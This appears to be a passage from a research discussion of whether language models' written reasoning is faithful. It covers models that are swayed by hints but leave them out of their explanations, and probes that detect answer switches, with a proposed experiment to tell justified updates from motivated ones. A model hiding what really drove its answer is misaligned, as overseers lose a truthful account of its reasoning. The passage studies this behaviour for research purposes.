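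Failing to mention the hint is a separate fault from biased reasoning. A model can update correctly on an expert's advice and then leave the expert out of its explanation. Howe and Carroll note that written reasoning can also faithfully record a biased process.

The probe might therefore be detecting ordinary uncertainty. A model that is uncertain of its answer should be easier to persuade, and its internal activity may reflect that uncertainty before it starts to write. Mirtaheri and Belkin say they do not yet know which features the probe uses or whether those features cause the switch.

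An experimenter could test this with hints of known value. In one condition, the prompt would say that a source is correct 80% of the time. In another, it would say that a random draw had selected an option and that the user would win a prize if that option was correct. The model should often follow the accurate source but ignore the draw. If a probe trained on switches caused by the prize gives equally high scores to justified switches, it detects any change of answer, whatever the reason. If it gives high scores only when the prize changes the answer, it may be detecting something closer to a directional motive.
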